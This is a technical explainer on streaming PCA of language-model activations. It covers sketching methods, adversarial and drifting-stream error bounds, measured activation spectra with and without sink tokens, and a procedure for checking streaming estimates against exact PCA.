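The exact covariance matrix is a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the data. The Frequent Directions method approximates this sum in less memory, with an error bound that holds for any data in any order. An early version appears in *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (2012). Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues give sharper bounds in *Frequent Directions* (2015).

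The method resembles a way of finding the most common words in a long text with only a few counters. When all the counters are in use, the program lowers them by the same amount until one reaches zero and can be used for a new word. Rare words disappear, but a word that is common enough always keeps a positive count.

Frequent Directions applies the same idea to directions. It stores a matrix B with ℓ rows and d columns, called a sketch, whose last row is always empty between updates:

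1. Put the next activation in the empty row.
2. Compute the SVD of B, and replace the rows with the singular directions, each multiplied by its singular value.
3. Subtract the smallest squared singular value from all the squared singular values. This empties the last row again.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are all n activations. For any unit vector u and any k below ℓ, Ghashami and colleagues prove that

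0 ≤ ‖Xu‖² − ‖Bu‖² ≤ T_k/(ℓ − k),

where T_k is the part of the total squared length that lies outside the best k directions. The sketch therefore never overstates the squared length along a direction, and never understates it by more than a known amount.

Each subtraction of δ reduces the sketch's squared length along any direction by at most δ, but reduces its total squared length by ℓδ. Since the total can't become negative, the subtractions sum to at most the total squared length of the data divided by ℓ. This proves the bound for k = 0, and a similar argument proves it for the other values of k.

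According to *Coresets and Sketches* (2016), keeping only the best approximation after every update can fail when the data drift, and the subtraction step in Frequent Directions prevents this. In the earlier example where scikit-learn's IncrementalPCA fails, each of ten batches contributes 10 units of squared variation along its own direction and 6 along a shared one. With four rows and k = 1, the Frequent Directions bound is 100/3, or about 33. The sketch therefore retains at least 26 of the 60 units along the shared direction and at most 10 along any other axis, so it identifies the shared direction. IncrementalPCA has no comparable rule for how many directions are enough.

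A faster version fills ℓ extra rows before each SVD, doubling the memory and taking on the order of dℓ operations per activation. Several machines can sketch different parts of the data, stack their sketches and shrink the result, with the same guarantee. But centring with a running mean would make the result depend on the order again. It is better to sketch the raw activations, compute their mean μ exactly, and use the top eigenvectors of BᵀB/n − μμᵀ. The mean then takes up roughly one extra row.

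The bound is weak when a direction has a small eigengap and much of the variance lies in other directions. In the example with eigenvalues 10, 8 and 820 copies of 0.1, the variance outside the top direction is 90, so a sketch with ℓ rows has a matrix error of at most 90/(ℓ − 1). The bound of Yu, Wang and Samworth then limits the sine of the angle between the estimated and true top directions to the same value. To guarantee a sine of at most 0.1, the sketch would need 901 rows, more than the 822 rows of the exact matrix. About 300 rows are enough for the plane of the top two directions, whose gap is 7.9 instead of 2.

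### Randomised sketches

A simpler sketch uses random numbers instead of an SVD. For each activation x, the program draws a vector g of ℓ independent standard normal numbers and adds gxᵀ to an ℓ × d matrix Y, which starts at zero. Y is a sum, so the error doesn't systematically depend on the order of the data. After the last activation, the top singular directions of Y estimate the principal directions.

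For a fixed unit vector u, ‖Yu‖²/ℓ equals ‖Xu‖² on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/ℓ) times ‖Xu‖². With ℓ = 200 rows, the typical error is 10%. The estimate is less accurate when u is chosen by searching for the best direction, because the search also finds directions where the random errors are large. When the variance is spread over many more than ℓ directions, these errors add roughly the total variance divided by ℓ to the estimate.

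Centring takes little extra work. The program also sums the vectors g, and at the end subtracts from Y the outer product of that sum and the mean activation. This gives exactly the same result as sketching centred activations with the same random numbers.

In experiments by Ghashami and colleagues, Frequent Directions was more accurate than random projections and the other sketches they tested at the same size. One of those sketches, which uses hashing to combine rows, needed less computation.

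The usual guarantee for both kinds of sketch is that, with memory on the order of d/ε, the variance along the estimated direction is at least λ₁ − ε(λ₂ + … + λ_d). In the example with eigenvalues 10 and 8, ε = 0.1 guarantees a variance of only 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 1. The second principal direction has a variance of 8, so it would satisfy this guarantee even though it is perpendicular to the first.

### When the order is as bad as possible

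Price and Xun (2024), in *Spectral Guarantees for Adversarial Streaming PCA*, show that their version of Oja's algorithm can find the top direction with little memory even when an adversary chooses both the data and their order. It succeeds when the eigenvalue ratio R = λ₁/λ₂ is larger than a constant times log n × log d. The sin-squared error is then at most on the order of (log d)/R, plus a negligible term. For n = 1,000,000 activations of width d = 4,096, log n × log d is about 115.

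The algorithm uses a constant step size η, because the activations that reveal the top direction could arrive at the beginning or at the end. The step size has to satisfy three conditions:

- ηnλ₁ must be larger than a multiple of log d, so that the top direction can grow from a random start.
- ηnλ₂ must be smaller than a fraction of 1/log n, so that the data can't push the estimate far in any other direction.
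- η times the squared length of each activation must be at most 1.

The first two conditions can both hold only when R is large. If the second is violated, an adversary can wait until the estimate is accurate and then end the stream with vectors that all tilt slightly to the same side. About 1/η such vectors can turn the estimate by an angle of about √(ηnλ₂).

The right step size is unknown in advance, so Price and Xun try many in parallel. For each one, their algorithm tracks how much the estimate would have grown without rescaling, because sufficient growth proves that the result is accurate. It then uses the smallest step size with enough growth. If the longest vector in the stream is too long for that step size, the algorithm returns that vector's direction instead.

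Price and Xun also prove that no method can do much better when R is a constant such as 2. For each constant R, there is a level of accuracy that no algorithm can guarantee without memory on the order of d² bits. The proof uses a stream of random vectors of +1s and −1s. Someone who knows half the entries of one early vector can add a few new vectors that match those entries, then learn about the other half from the estimated top direction. They can repeat this for every early vector by restarting from the same memory state, so that state must contain information about roughly d² entries.

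A stricter limit applies to methods that can merge sketches from separate machines, such as Frequent Directions and randomised sketches. They need memory on the order of d²/R² bits to keep the sin-squared error below 0.1. If memory is roughly proportional to d, R must be at least about √d, which is 64 at width 4,096. The limit does not apply to Oja's algorithm, which processes one long sequence.

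Shuffling relaxes these requirements but doesn't remove them. Kacham and Woodruff (2024), in *Approximating the Top Eigenvector in Random Order Streams*, study arbitrary data that arrive in random order. In this setting, Price and Xun's method needs R to be only on the order of log d, or about 8 at width 4,096. Kacham and Woodruff also construct data where R is slightly below that order and the method fails with any fixed step size, even after shuffling.

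Their own method works for any R above a sufficiently large constant. It resembles the noisy power method, with about log d blocks, but must store the longest vectors separately because a single very long vector could determine the top direction but appear in only one block. The memory grows with the number of long vectors, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable for any highly accurate method. The squared cosine between the estimate and the true direction is at least 1 − O(1/√R), which is only 0.29 when R = 2 and the hidden constant is one.

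### With and without sink tokens

We can apply these results to a residual stream using the earlier example of sink tokens, where the variance is about 976 along the sink direction, 0.1 and 0.05 along the two leading content directions, and 0.001 along each of 850 others.

With the sinks included, R is about 9,800, far above the 115 from Price and Xun's condition if its constant is modest. Their version of Oja's algorithm would then find the sink direction whatever order the tokens arrive in, with a sin-squared error of about 0.001 if the constant in the error bound is one. But this direction contains almost no information about the text.

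Without the sinks, R is 2 and the guarantee no longer applies. Real content directions are unlikely to give a much higher ratio. If the top direction held 10% of the variance, a ratio of 115 would require every other direction to hold less than 0.09%. The lower bound also rules out a small-memory method that is accurate for every possible stream with such a ratio. Such a method could still work on ordinary text, because a random sample of documents is much closer to independent data than to an adversary's stream.

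Frequent Directions gives a useful guarantee in both cases, because its bound doesn't depend on the variance along the top k directions. Without the sinks, a sketch of about 360 rows guarantees a sine error of at most 0.1 for the leading content direction. With perfectly aligned sinks, about 510 rows guarantee the same accuracy for the plane containing the sink direction and the leading content direction. In 32-bit numbers at width 4,096, the larger sketch takes 8.4 MB, compared with 67 MB for the exact matrix. The faster version of the sketch takes twice as much memory. If the sinks are not perfectly aligned, their differences add to the variance outside the top directions, and the sketch needs more rows.

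For many directions, the guarantee on captured variance is more practical. Ghashami and colleagues prove that projecting onto the sketch's top k directions loses at most 1 + k/(ℓ − k) times as much squared length as projecting onto the best k directions. With k = 64 and ℓ = 704, the loss is at most 10% larger than the minimum. If the best 64 directions captured 80% of the variance, the sketch's would capture at least 78%, whatever order the tokens arrived in. For a single layer of width 4,096, this sketch takes 11.5 MB, but the exact covariance matrix is still the simpler choice. For the 80 joined layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the sketch takes 1.8 GB, compared with 1.7 TB for the exact matrix.

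## What happens when the activation distribution changes during the stream?

When the distribution of activations drifts, older activations reflect directions that are out of date. Beyond a certain point, more data won't improve any algorithm's estimate of the current directions. A streaming method can still track a slowly moving subspace if it gives old data less weight at the right rate. Activations can also change along a text without any drift in the stream. If a researcher draws texts and positions at random from a fixed corpus, the activations still have a single covariance matrix.

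### Position within a text

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how activations change along a text in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text. At each position they took activations from many texts, rescaled them to length one, and estimated

1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix at that position. This measure of intrinsic dimension equals k if the activations spread evenly over k directions, and 1 if they all lie on one line. It rose steadily with position. When they shuffled the positions within each text, it stayed nearly constant.

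Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts in each activation. A shared mean that shrinks along the text could explain part of it, because the measure uses the second-moment matrix, which includes the mean. If the mean of the rescaled activations has squared length 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is at least 0.5 and the measure is at most 4, however the activations vary around that mean. A shrinking mean would therefore raise the measure without any new direction of variation.

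They also computed the cosine similarity between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The pattern of similarities differed across positions, so a single autocorrelation curve can't describe a whole text.

In a third measurement, they centred the activations at one position and projected each onto the span of the preceding activations in its own text. With 500 tokens of context, the projection contained up to 80% of the variance. Some of this is unavoidable, because a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain 22% of the variance on average at Gemma 2 2B's width of 2,304. The span of activations from an unrelated text would contain more, because all texts share the dominant principal directions.

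None of this prevents PCA from having a fixed target. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each activation into a global mean, an average effect of its position, an average effect of its text, and a remainder. The same idea works for the covariance matrix. If μₜ and Cₜ are the mean and covariance matrix at position t, and every position is equally likely, the pooled covariance matrix is

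C = average of Cₜ + average of (μₜ − μ)(μₜ − μ)ᵀ.

This matrix is the same no matter how the activations change from position to position. If each update uses one whole document drawn at random, every update also has the same expected matrix, as the theorems for independent batches require.

The pooled matrix depends on passage length. Suppose the variance along a direction u is 4 at the first 128 positions and 1 afterwards, while the variance along v is always 2. With passages of 128 tokens, u is the top principal direction. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the variance along u averages only 1.4, so v is the top direction. Two researchers who split the same corpus into passages of different lengths can therefore correctly compute different principal directions.

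### When the stream really drifts

The expected matrix changes when a program reads a corpus in order, when a deployed model's users change topics, or when the model is still training.

A researcher who streams a corpus in order usually wants the principal directions of the whole corpus. Suppose the first half is code, with variance 4 along u and 1 along v, and the second half is novels, with variance 1 along u and 3 along v. If the two halves have the same mean, the overall variances are 2.5 and 2, so u is the top direction. The exact covariance matrix gives this answer in any order. Oja's algorithm with a constant step size ends near v if the second half is long enough to outweigh the first half's influence. Decaying step sizes give early tokens more influence, so the result depends on which half comes first. Shuffling the documents avoids both problems.

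A live stream can't be shuffled, and the useful target is usually the current principal directions, not an average over the past.

### Why more data stop helping

Bienstock, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Streaming PCA*, which they revised in 2026, model a stream whose principal directions move a little at every step. Data point t has mean zero and covariance matrix Sₜ + σ²I. The matrix Sₜ has rank k and holds the signal, and σ² is the noise variance in every direction. Two conditions limit how Sₜ can change:

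- Its k-th eigenvalue, the signal strength, is never below δ.
- The norm of Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁ is never above Γ, the drift budget for one step.

One step can therefore turn the top k directions by an angle whose sine is at most about g = Γ/δ. The task is to estimate the subspace at the last step, T. The error is the sine of the largest principal angle, so its square is comparable to a sin-squared error.

Bienstock and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some stream within the budget leads to an expected error of at least a constant times

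(gN)^(1/3) + (N/T)^(1/2), where N = dσ²(σ² + δ)/δ²,

as long as this is below 1. The second term is the usual sampling error, which disappears as the stream gets longer. The first doesn't depend on T at all, so it is a floor.

A simple calculation gives the same floor. An estimate from the latest n data points has a sampling error of about √(N/n). During those n steps, the subspace can turn by up to ng. These two quantities are equal when n = N^(1/3)/g^(2/3), where each is (gN)^(1/3).

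For example, suppose d = 4,096, σ² = 0.1, δ = 10 and the relative drift g is one in a million per step. Then N is about 41. With constants set to one, the error floor is about 0.035, which corresponds to an angle of 2 degrees or a sin-squared error of 0.0012. The sampling error falls to the same level after about 35,000 data points.

| Latest data points used | Sampling error | Largest error from drift | Sum |
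|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.203 | 0.001 | 0.204 |
| 10,000 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| 35,000 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 300,000 | 0.012 | 0.300 | 0.312 |

The floor scales with the cube root of the drift rate, so halving the floor requires drift eight times slower. Correlated tokens raise the floor. If correlation within documents multiplies the sampling variance by 11.2, as in an earlier example, the floor rises from 0.035 to 0.077.

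The proof uses a stream that stays still for most of its length, then turns at full speed towards one of many possible end points. Only data from the turn help distinguish the end points. For end points separated by an angle s, the turn lasts about s/g steps, and each step provides information proportional to s². The total information therefore grows as s³/g, which leads to the cube root. The proof doesn't assume a memory limit, so the floor also applies to exact PCA.

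This is a worst case among the streams the budget allows. If a subspace turns predictably, an algorithm could extrapolate its movement. The estimate can also become very accurate between moves if the subspace moves only occasionally.

### Block sizes, and a gap between two guarantees

Because the noisy power method replaces its estimate after every block, the block size B determines how much old data it remembers. Bienstock and colleagues compare each block's average matrix with the true covariance matrix at the end of the block. Apart from constants and logarithms, the difference is at most

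√(V/B) + BΓ/2,

where V measures the noise in single data points. The first term favours large blocks and the second favours small ones. The best block size is proportional to Γ^(−2/3), and in the example it is again about 35,000.

With that block size, the method's error is at most of order

(g(dσ² + kδ)(σ² + δ)/δ²)^(1/3) + 0.7^(T/B).

This assumes the k signal eigenvalues are similar in size. The second term is the remaining effect of the random start, which takes about ten blocks (350,000 data points) to fall below the floor. In the example, the first term is 0.035 for k = 1 and 0.047 for k = 64. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a much smaller error when the total noise dσ² is at least as large as the total signal kδ.

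For Oja's algorithm, the step size has the same role as 1/B, and the best value of its inverse is also proportional to Γ^(−2/3). But the guarantee is much weaker. The main term is of order

(d(σ² + δ)/δ)^(2/3) × g^(1/3),

which is 2.6 in the example, too large to be informative. Lowering it to 0.035 would require drift about 400,000 times slower.

The difference comes from the proofs. Bienstock and colleagues analyze Oja's product of random matrices with an inequality that depends on the largest possible squared length of a data point, which grows with d. The sharper analyses described earlier for a fixed target use the average noise V instead, but they rely on the estimate converging to one subspace. Whether a proof based on V can work for a moving subspace is an open question.

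In their experiments, Oja's algorithm did not appear to be this much worse. They generated streams of 144,000 points with d = 100 and k = 5, in which one direction turned at a constant speed. With drift, both methods had the lowest error at an intermediate setting. The best block size and the best inverse step size both scaled as Γ^(−2/3) and differed only by a constant factor.

They also ran both methods on the daily returns of 137 companies from 1980 to 2022, using exact PCA on the last 500 days as the reference. After they rescaled the step sizes by a constant for each k, the two methods' error curves almost coincided, even though these returns have heavier tails than the theory allows. But the data have only 137 dimensions, far fewer than 4,096, and the disputed factor grows with d.

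### Estimating the speed of drift

The best block size depends on Γ, which a researcher would have to estimate. Comparing the covariance matrices of two successive windows of data overestimates the drift, because sampling noise makes the matrices differ even when the activation distribution hasn't changed.

Bienstock and colleagues remove most of this noise by splitting each window into odd-numbered and even-numbered points. For each half, they compute the change from one window to the next, then multiply the two resulting matrices entry by entry and sum the products. The sampling errors of the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero, which leaves mostly the real change. The square root of the sum, divided by the window length, estimates the drift per step. This estimate tends to be larger than the change in norm that the budget limits, because it adds up changes in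 every direction.

Splitting text token by token would put neighbouring tokens in different halves and make the errors correlated. Assigning whole documents to one half or the other avoids this. The calculation doesn't require a d × d matrix, because each half keeps only its top k directions and eigenvalues. If one matrix has directions vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ and another has directions wⱼ with eigenvalues κⱼ, the sum of their entrywise products is Σ λᵢκⱼ(vᵢᵀwⱼ)².

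The drift in the stock data was very uneven. With 100-day windows, the two largest changes, in windows ending in August 2008 and March 2020, were more than thirty times the median. A single value of Γ describes such a stream poorly. A block size suited to the typical drift would be too large during a crisis, but shrinking it to suit the crisis would make the estimates needlessly noisy the rest of the time. Conversations that change subject abruptly may well have the same problem.

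### Constant or decaying steps

Decaying step sizes suit a fixed target, but if the target moves, the steps must stop shrinking at some point or the estimate will fall further and further behind.

Saad-Falcon, Ancelin and Romberg (2025), in *Global Convergence of Adaptive Sensing for Principal Eigenvector Estimation*, analyse both cases for a variant of Oja's algorithm that reads only two numbers from each data point. One is the point's projection onto the current estimate, and the other is its projection onto a random perpendicular direction. Once the expected sin-squared error x is below one half, each update changes it to at most

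(1 − η)x + Sη²,

where η is a rescaled step size and S is a noise constant. An update removes a fraction η of the error and adds a small amount of noise.

When the target is fixed and the step size is constant, the error stops falling at about Sη, where the two effects balance. If the step size is instead 2/(4S + t) after t updates, the error keeps falling in proportion to 1/t.

If the target also moves, and each move adds V to the sin-squared error, the error settles at about Sη + V/η, where η is the step size. Here V measures how fast the target moves, not the noise in single data points. When η is small, the second term is large because the algorithm corrects too little of each move. The best constant step size is √(V/S), and Saad-Falcon and colleagues give the resulting error as V + √(VS).

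They simulated this in ten dimensions, turning the target by a random angle at each step. At every speed they tried, the error settled at a steady level no higher than the formula's bound. With their settings, S is 900, so the bound is about 0.01 at the slowest speed, V = 10⁻⁷, and 0.95 at the fastest, V = 10⁻³, where it is almost uninformative.

Squared errors add up like this only if the target keeps changing direction. If it always turns the same way, the angles themselves add up, and the drift term becomes V/η² instead of V/η. The same trade-off appears in other estimation problems with moving targets. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021), the tracking error contains one term proportional to η and another to 1/η². *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for the total error over a whole stream. Its bound also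 has a term for a poor starting point, and larger steps reduce that term too. Balancing η against 1/η² gives the cube root that appears in Bienstock and colleagues' result.

In the earlier example, suppose the target always turns the same way, by a millionth of a radian per token. A constant step that removes 1/35,000 of the error per token leaves the estimate about 0.035 radians (2 degrees) behind the target. Steps that remove 1/t of the error at token t give every token equal weight. After a million tokens, the target has turned by a full radian and the estimate is about half a radian behind, a sin-squared error of 0.23. The estimate has very little sampling noise by then, so it would look stable despite being wrong.

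With a small constant step, the algorithm takes a long time to recover from a random start. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* recommends starting with larger steps and reducing them in stages towards the best constant value instead of towards zero. At each stage, the new step size is halfway between the current one and that value. The paper analyzes how to find a moving minimum, and PCA roughly fits its assumptions only once the estimate is already close to the right answer.

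The exact covariance matrix, History PCA and IncrementalPCA all give old and new data equal weight, but a similar change can let them track a changing distribution. To give recent data more weight in the exact covariance matrix C, a program can replace C with (1 − η)C + ηxxᵀ for each new centred activation x. This takes no extra memory and tracks every principal direction at once.

### While the model is training

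*Ori* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses streaming PCA to track the main directions of a language model's weight-matrix gradients as they change during training. Its optimiser saves memory by keeping running statistics only for the part of each gradient that lies in the subspace spanned by these directions.

To measure the drift, they trained a 60-million-parameter model and compared the top k gradient directions at each step with those ten steps later. After an initial phase, the average squared cosine of the principal angles settled between 0.55 and 0.75 for k = 8, 32 and 128. This corresponds to an average squared sine of 0.25 to 0.45 after only ten steps, though Luo and colleagues call the drift slow. Some of the change is probably sampling noise, because each subspace comes from the gradient of a single batch. The overlap for k = 128 is weaker evidence of slow drift, because the model's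 width is 256 and two random 128-dimensional subspaces of that space have an average squared cosine of 0.5.

The optimiser updates its subspace every 20 training steps with a method based on Oja++, the variant that adds its directions in stages. Each update starts from a mixture of 99% old directions and 1% random noise. Starting from entirely random directions produced clearly worse models, and leaving out the noise produced slightly worse ones. Updating less often also made the models worse, especially when the subspace had only eight dimensions.

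On a billion-parameter model with a 128-dimensional subspace, Ori reached a perplexity of 21.6. GaLore, which computes a new subspace with an SVD every 200 steps, reached 26.5, and ordinary training with full gradients reached 19.9. With 512 dimensions, GaLore did better than Ori, at 16.9 against 18.5. Ori also updates its subspace ten times as often as GaLore, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Oja's algorithm.

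Luo and colleagues also prove a guarantee for Oja's algorithm that concerns captured squared length instead of angles. They divide the stream into segments of T updates, with a target that can move by λ between segments, and assume that no data point is longer than 1. Over many segments without added noise, the average loss of squared length per update is at most about

2√(k^(3/2) dλ/T).

For k = 1, d = 4,096 and a movement of 0.01 every 10,000 updates, this is 0.13. The guarantee levels off as the stream gets longer, like the error in Bienstock and colleagues' paper.

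Gradients change for different reasons from activations, so the measured speed doesn't apply to the residual stream. A researcher who wants to follow activations during training can avoid tracking by saving copies of the model at intervals and running PCA on each copy's activations for the same texts.

### Changing topic inside a running model

The compression method OjaKV is a direct test of Oja's algorithm on a changing stream of text, though it tracks the keys and values inside attention modules, not the residual stream. Zhu and colleagues designed it because existing methods compute a subspace once from sample texts, and that subspace can fit a new kind of text poorly.

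The method starts from such a precomputed subspace, with orthonormal directions in the columns of U. For a new group of keys or values with second-moment matrix M, the update is

U + η(MU − UUᵀMU),

followed by orthonormalisation. The subtracted term removes the part of the change that already lies in the subspace. When the model reads a prompt, OjaKV averages neighbouring vectors and makes one update from the whole prompt. While the model generates text, it collects new vectors and updates again every 32 tokens. The default step size is a constant 0.1, in keeping with a target that may keep moving.

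OjaKV also leaves some prompt tokens uncompressed. It chooses those for which compression would most disturb the attention of recent tokens.

To test the updates alone, Zhu and colleagues computed a subspace from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and applied it to news articles from MultiNews. They measured the residual energy, which is the share of the activations' squared length outside the subspace. They also measured the overlap with the subspace that PCA finds on the news articles, defined as the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces.

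| Subspace | Tested on | Residual energy | Overlap with the news subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| From WikiText-2 | WikiText-2 | 0.035 | |
| From WikiText-2 | MultiNews | 0.255 | 0.597 |
| After Oja updates on a short piece of MultiNews | MultiNews | 0.097 | 0.653 |

The change of corpus raised the residual energy sevenfold, and the updates reversed about 72% of the increase. The overlap improved much less, because it counts all directions equally, while residual energy depends mostly on the directions with the most energy. The updates probably corrected a few of these important directions and left many minor ones wrong. The resulting estimate is good enough for compression but still poor for interpreting individual directions.

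Zhu and colleagues then compared the full method with a fixed subspace on long-text tasks. RULER tests retrieval from prompts of 16,000 tokens, LongBench covers a range of tasks including question answering and code, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition. The percentages in the first column give the size of the compressed key-value cache relative to the full cache.

| Test | No compression | Fixed subspace | OjaKV |
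|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 80% | 74 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| RULER, 60% | 74 | 23.4 | 40.0 |
| LongBench with Llama 3.1 8B, 80% | 33.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 |
| LongBench with Llama 3.1 8B, 60% | 33.7 | 15.7 | 20.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 0 | 13.0 |

Most of the gain on RULER comes from the uncompressed tokens. On four of its tasks, leaving those tokens uncompressed raised the fixed subspace's average score from 39 to 57, and the Oja updates added only two or three points. The AIME result is better evidence for the updates, because every method left the short prompt uncompressed and nearly all the compressed tokens came from the model's own long reasoning. But AIME has only 30 problems, so 13% means about four correct answers.

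The updates made generation 11% to 13% slower, but some may be unnecessary. In a preliminary analysis, Zhu and colleagues found that the compression error during generation often rose in a few sudden spikes instead of steadily. They suggest updating only when the error rises. For a stream of activations, the equivalent signal is the residual energy of recent tokens. Monitoring it takes almost no extra computation because Oja's algorithm already computes each token's projection onto the current directions.

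## How can an estimate from a real model be checked?

The surest check is to compute the exact covariance matrix at one layer, run the streaming method on the same activations, and measure the angles between the two sets of principal directions. This takes little memory at ordinary model widths, but no published study appears to have done it for the residual stream. Even if the two sets agree, the corpus may have been too small to determine the directions, and the directions may not matter.

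### The closest published tests

The updated version of EigenGame recovered exact principal directions, but on embeddings from Google's Meena model. The OjaKV study compared its subspace with an exact one, but for the keys and values inside attention modules.

The test on data closest to the residual stream comes from fine-tuning. In *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning via Explained Variance Adaptation*, Paischer, Hauzenberger and colleagues (2024) add a small trainable correction BA to each frozen weight matrix. They set the rows of A to the principal directions of that matrix's inputs, which they find with an incremental SVD similar to scikit-learn's. The procedure stops once every direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its estimate from before the latest batch. The inputs to five of the seven weight matrices in each Llama layer are residual-stream vectors after RMSNorm.

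On a set of maths problems, the directions for Llama 2 7B converged after about 90 batches of four examples. When Paischer and colleagues repeated the run with ten random batch orders, the first ten directions stayed mostly the same, while the later ones varied but remained strongly correlated between runs. Batches of 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples also gave mostly the same directions.

The similarity between the ten runs is evidence that the estimate is stable, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the study doesn't compare it with exact PCA. An incremental method can discard a shared direction after every batch, whatever the batch order, so all ten runs could produce the same wrong estimate. The stopping rule is also weak, because a cosine of 0.99 allows the estimate to turn by 8 degrees per batch. Later batches also move the estimate less simply because each is a smaller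 share of the data seen so far.

### Measured eigenvalues, with and without sink tokens

The eigenvalues determine how many directions any method could recover. Delisle and Tan used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text to measure the top direction's share of the variance in the middle layer of ten models, after subtracting the mean. The table shows the results for eight of these models.

| Model | Variance in the top direction |
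|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 93.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% |

Leaving out the first token of each text cut the share in Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5 7B it stayed at 99.7%, presumably because sinks also occur later in the text.

The concentration also depends on the layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place it between roughly 20% and 85% of the way through a model, and in Pythia 410M it always begins at layer 5. In Pythia 1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a much smaller top share at the final layer. Spectra that pool several layers are harder to interpret because they include differences between layers as well as between tokens. Lee and Vijayan pooled all layers when they found 40% to 90% in 30 directions.

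In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) give the best measurement of the spectrum without sinks. They took 10 million activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and excluded any whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. They computed the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. It ranges from 1, when only one singular value is above zero, to the full width d, when all are equal. For the residual stream it was about 90% of the width, and every singular value was more than 1% of the largest.

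A simple curve fits these figures, although they do not give the individual eigenvalues. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−0.7), the effective rank at width 4,096 is 90%. The top direction holds 2.7% of the variance, close to the 3% that Delisle and Tan measured in the same model. The top 64 directions hold about 24%, and the top 2,060 or so hold 80%.

If the sinks were put back, this curve would describe only the remaining 3.1% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the first and second eigenvalues would be about 3,000 times the gap between the second and third, so a method that finds the top direction accurately may still fail to find the next one.

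### What a smooth spectrum means far down the list

A spectrum in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α) is called a power law. According to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), such spectra are common in language model representations. The gap after the k-th eigenvalue is approximately

λₖ − λₖ₊₁ ≈ (α/k) λₖ.

With α = 0.7, the 64th and 65th eigenvalues differ by only 1.1%. The list of eigenvalues has no cutoff that separates important directions from the rest, and each direction is harder to distinguish from its neighbours than the one before it.

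The earlier first-order formula for the error on normal data shows how much harder it is to estimate directions further down the list. For direction k, the formula sums λₖλⱼ/(λₖ − λⱼ)² over all other directions j, and the nearest neighbours contribute most of the total. For large k the sum is about 3.3k²/α², so estimating a direction twice as far down the list to the same accuracy takes about four times as much data. The table applies the full formula to the curve with α = 0.7.

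| Target | Independent activations for a sin-squared error of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 4,500 |
| Direction 10 | 85,000 |
| Direction 64 | 2.8 million |
| Direction 1,000 | 670 million |
| Subspace of the top 64, average over its angles | 100,000 |

These token counts are for exact PCA, so no streaming method can be expected to need fewer. Correlation within documents raises the counts. With the factor of 11.2 from the earlier example, estimating direction 64 would take about 31 million tokens. As in the earlier examples, the subspace is much easier to estimate than its individual directions.

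Real spectra can depart from a power law, and the departures can help in checking an estimate. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) measures how well a power law fits the singular values at each layer, and interprets a poor fit as a sign of bumps, kinks or plateaus. A sharp drop is a good place to choose k, because the eigengap there is large. On a plateau the singular values are nearly equal, so the directions are meaningful only as a group.

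The shape may also change with model size. *Spectral Lens* (2026) fits the exponent over a different range of eigenvalues for models with 12, 36 and 48 layers. Its reason is that larger models learn more distinct directions, so the unresolved tail starts further down the list of eigenvalues. The exponent also matters for compression. In artificial spectra, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) finds that fewer than 10% of directions hold 80% of the variance once α exceeds about 1.2.

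### A checking procedure

The reference and the streaming run must use the same tokens, the same centring and the same rule for sinks. Otherwise they estimate different matrices, and a disagreement between their results is not evidence of an error in the algorithm.

1. Build the exact covariance matrix at one layer while the streaming method processes the same activations. Use 64-bit numbers if the sinks stay in.
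2. Compute the principal angles between the exact and streaming subspaces for several values of k, such as 1, 2, 5, 10 and 64.
3. Repeat the streaming run with different random starts and document orders.
4. Divide the corpus into two halves, and compare the directions from each half, using both methods.
5. Measure captured variance on text that neither run has used, with the sinks included and then without them.

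Measuring the error at several values of k helps distinguish a small eigengap from a failure to converge. If directions 5 and 6 have nearly equal variance, the error will be large at k = 5 but may be small at k = 4 and k = 6. An error that stays large at every k suggests badly chosen step sizes or too few updates. Chance agreement is low, because two random 64-dimensional subspaces at width 4,096 have an average squared cosine of 1.6%.

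Exact PCA gives the same result every time, apart from rounding, so any variation between streaming runs in step 3 comes from the algorithm.

Step 4 measures sampling error, which the reference cannot reveal because exact PCA on a small sample is also inaccurate. An estimate from half the corpus has twice the expected squared error of one from the whole corpus, and the errors of two independent halves add. The sin-squared error between the halves is therefore about four times that of the whole-corpus estimate. If exact PCA on the halves gives 0.04, the whole-corpus estimate has an error of about 0.01. This works only when errors are small and the halves are independent, so each document, and preferably each website, should go entirely into one half.

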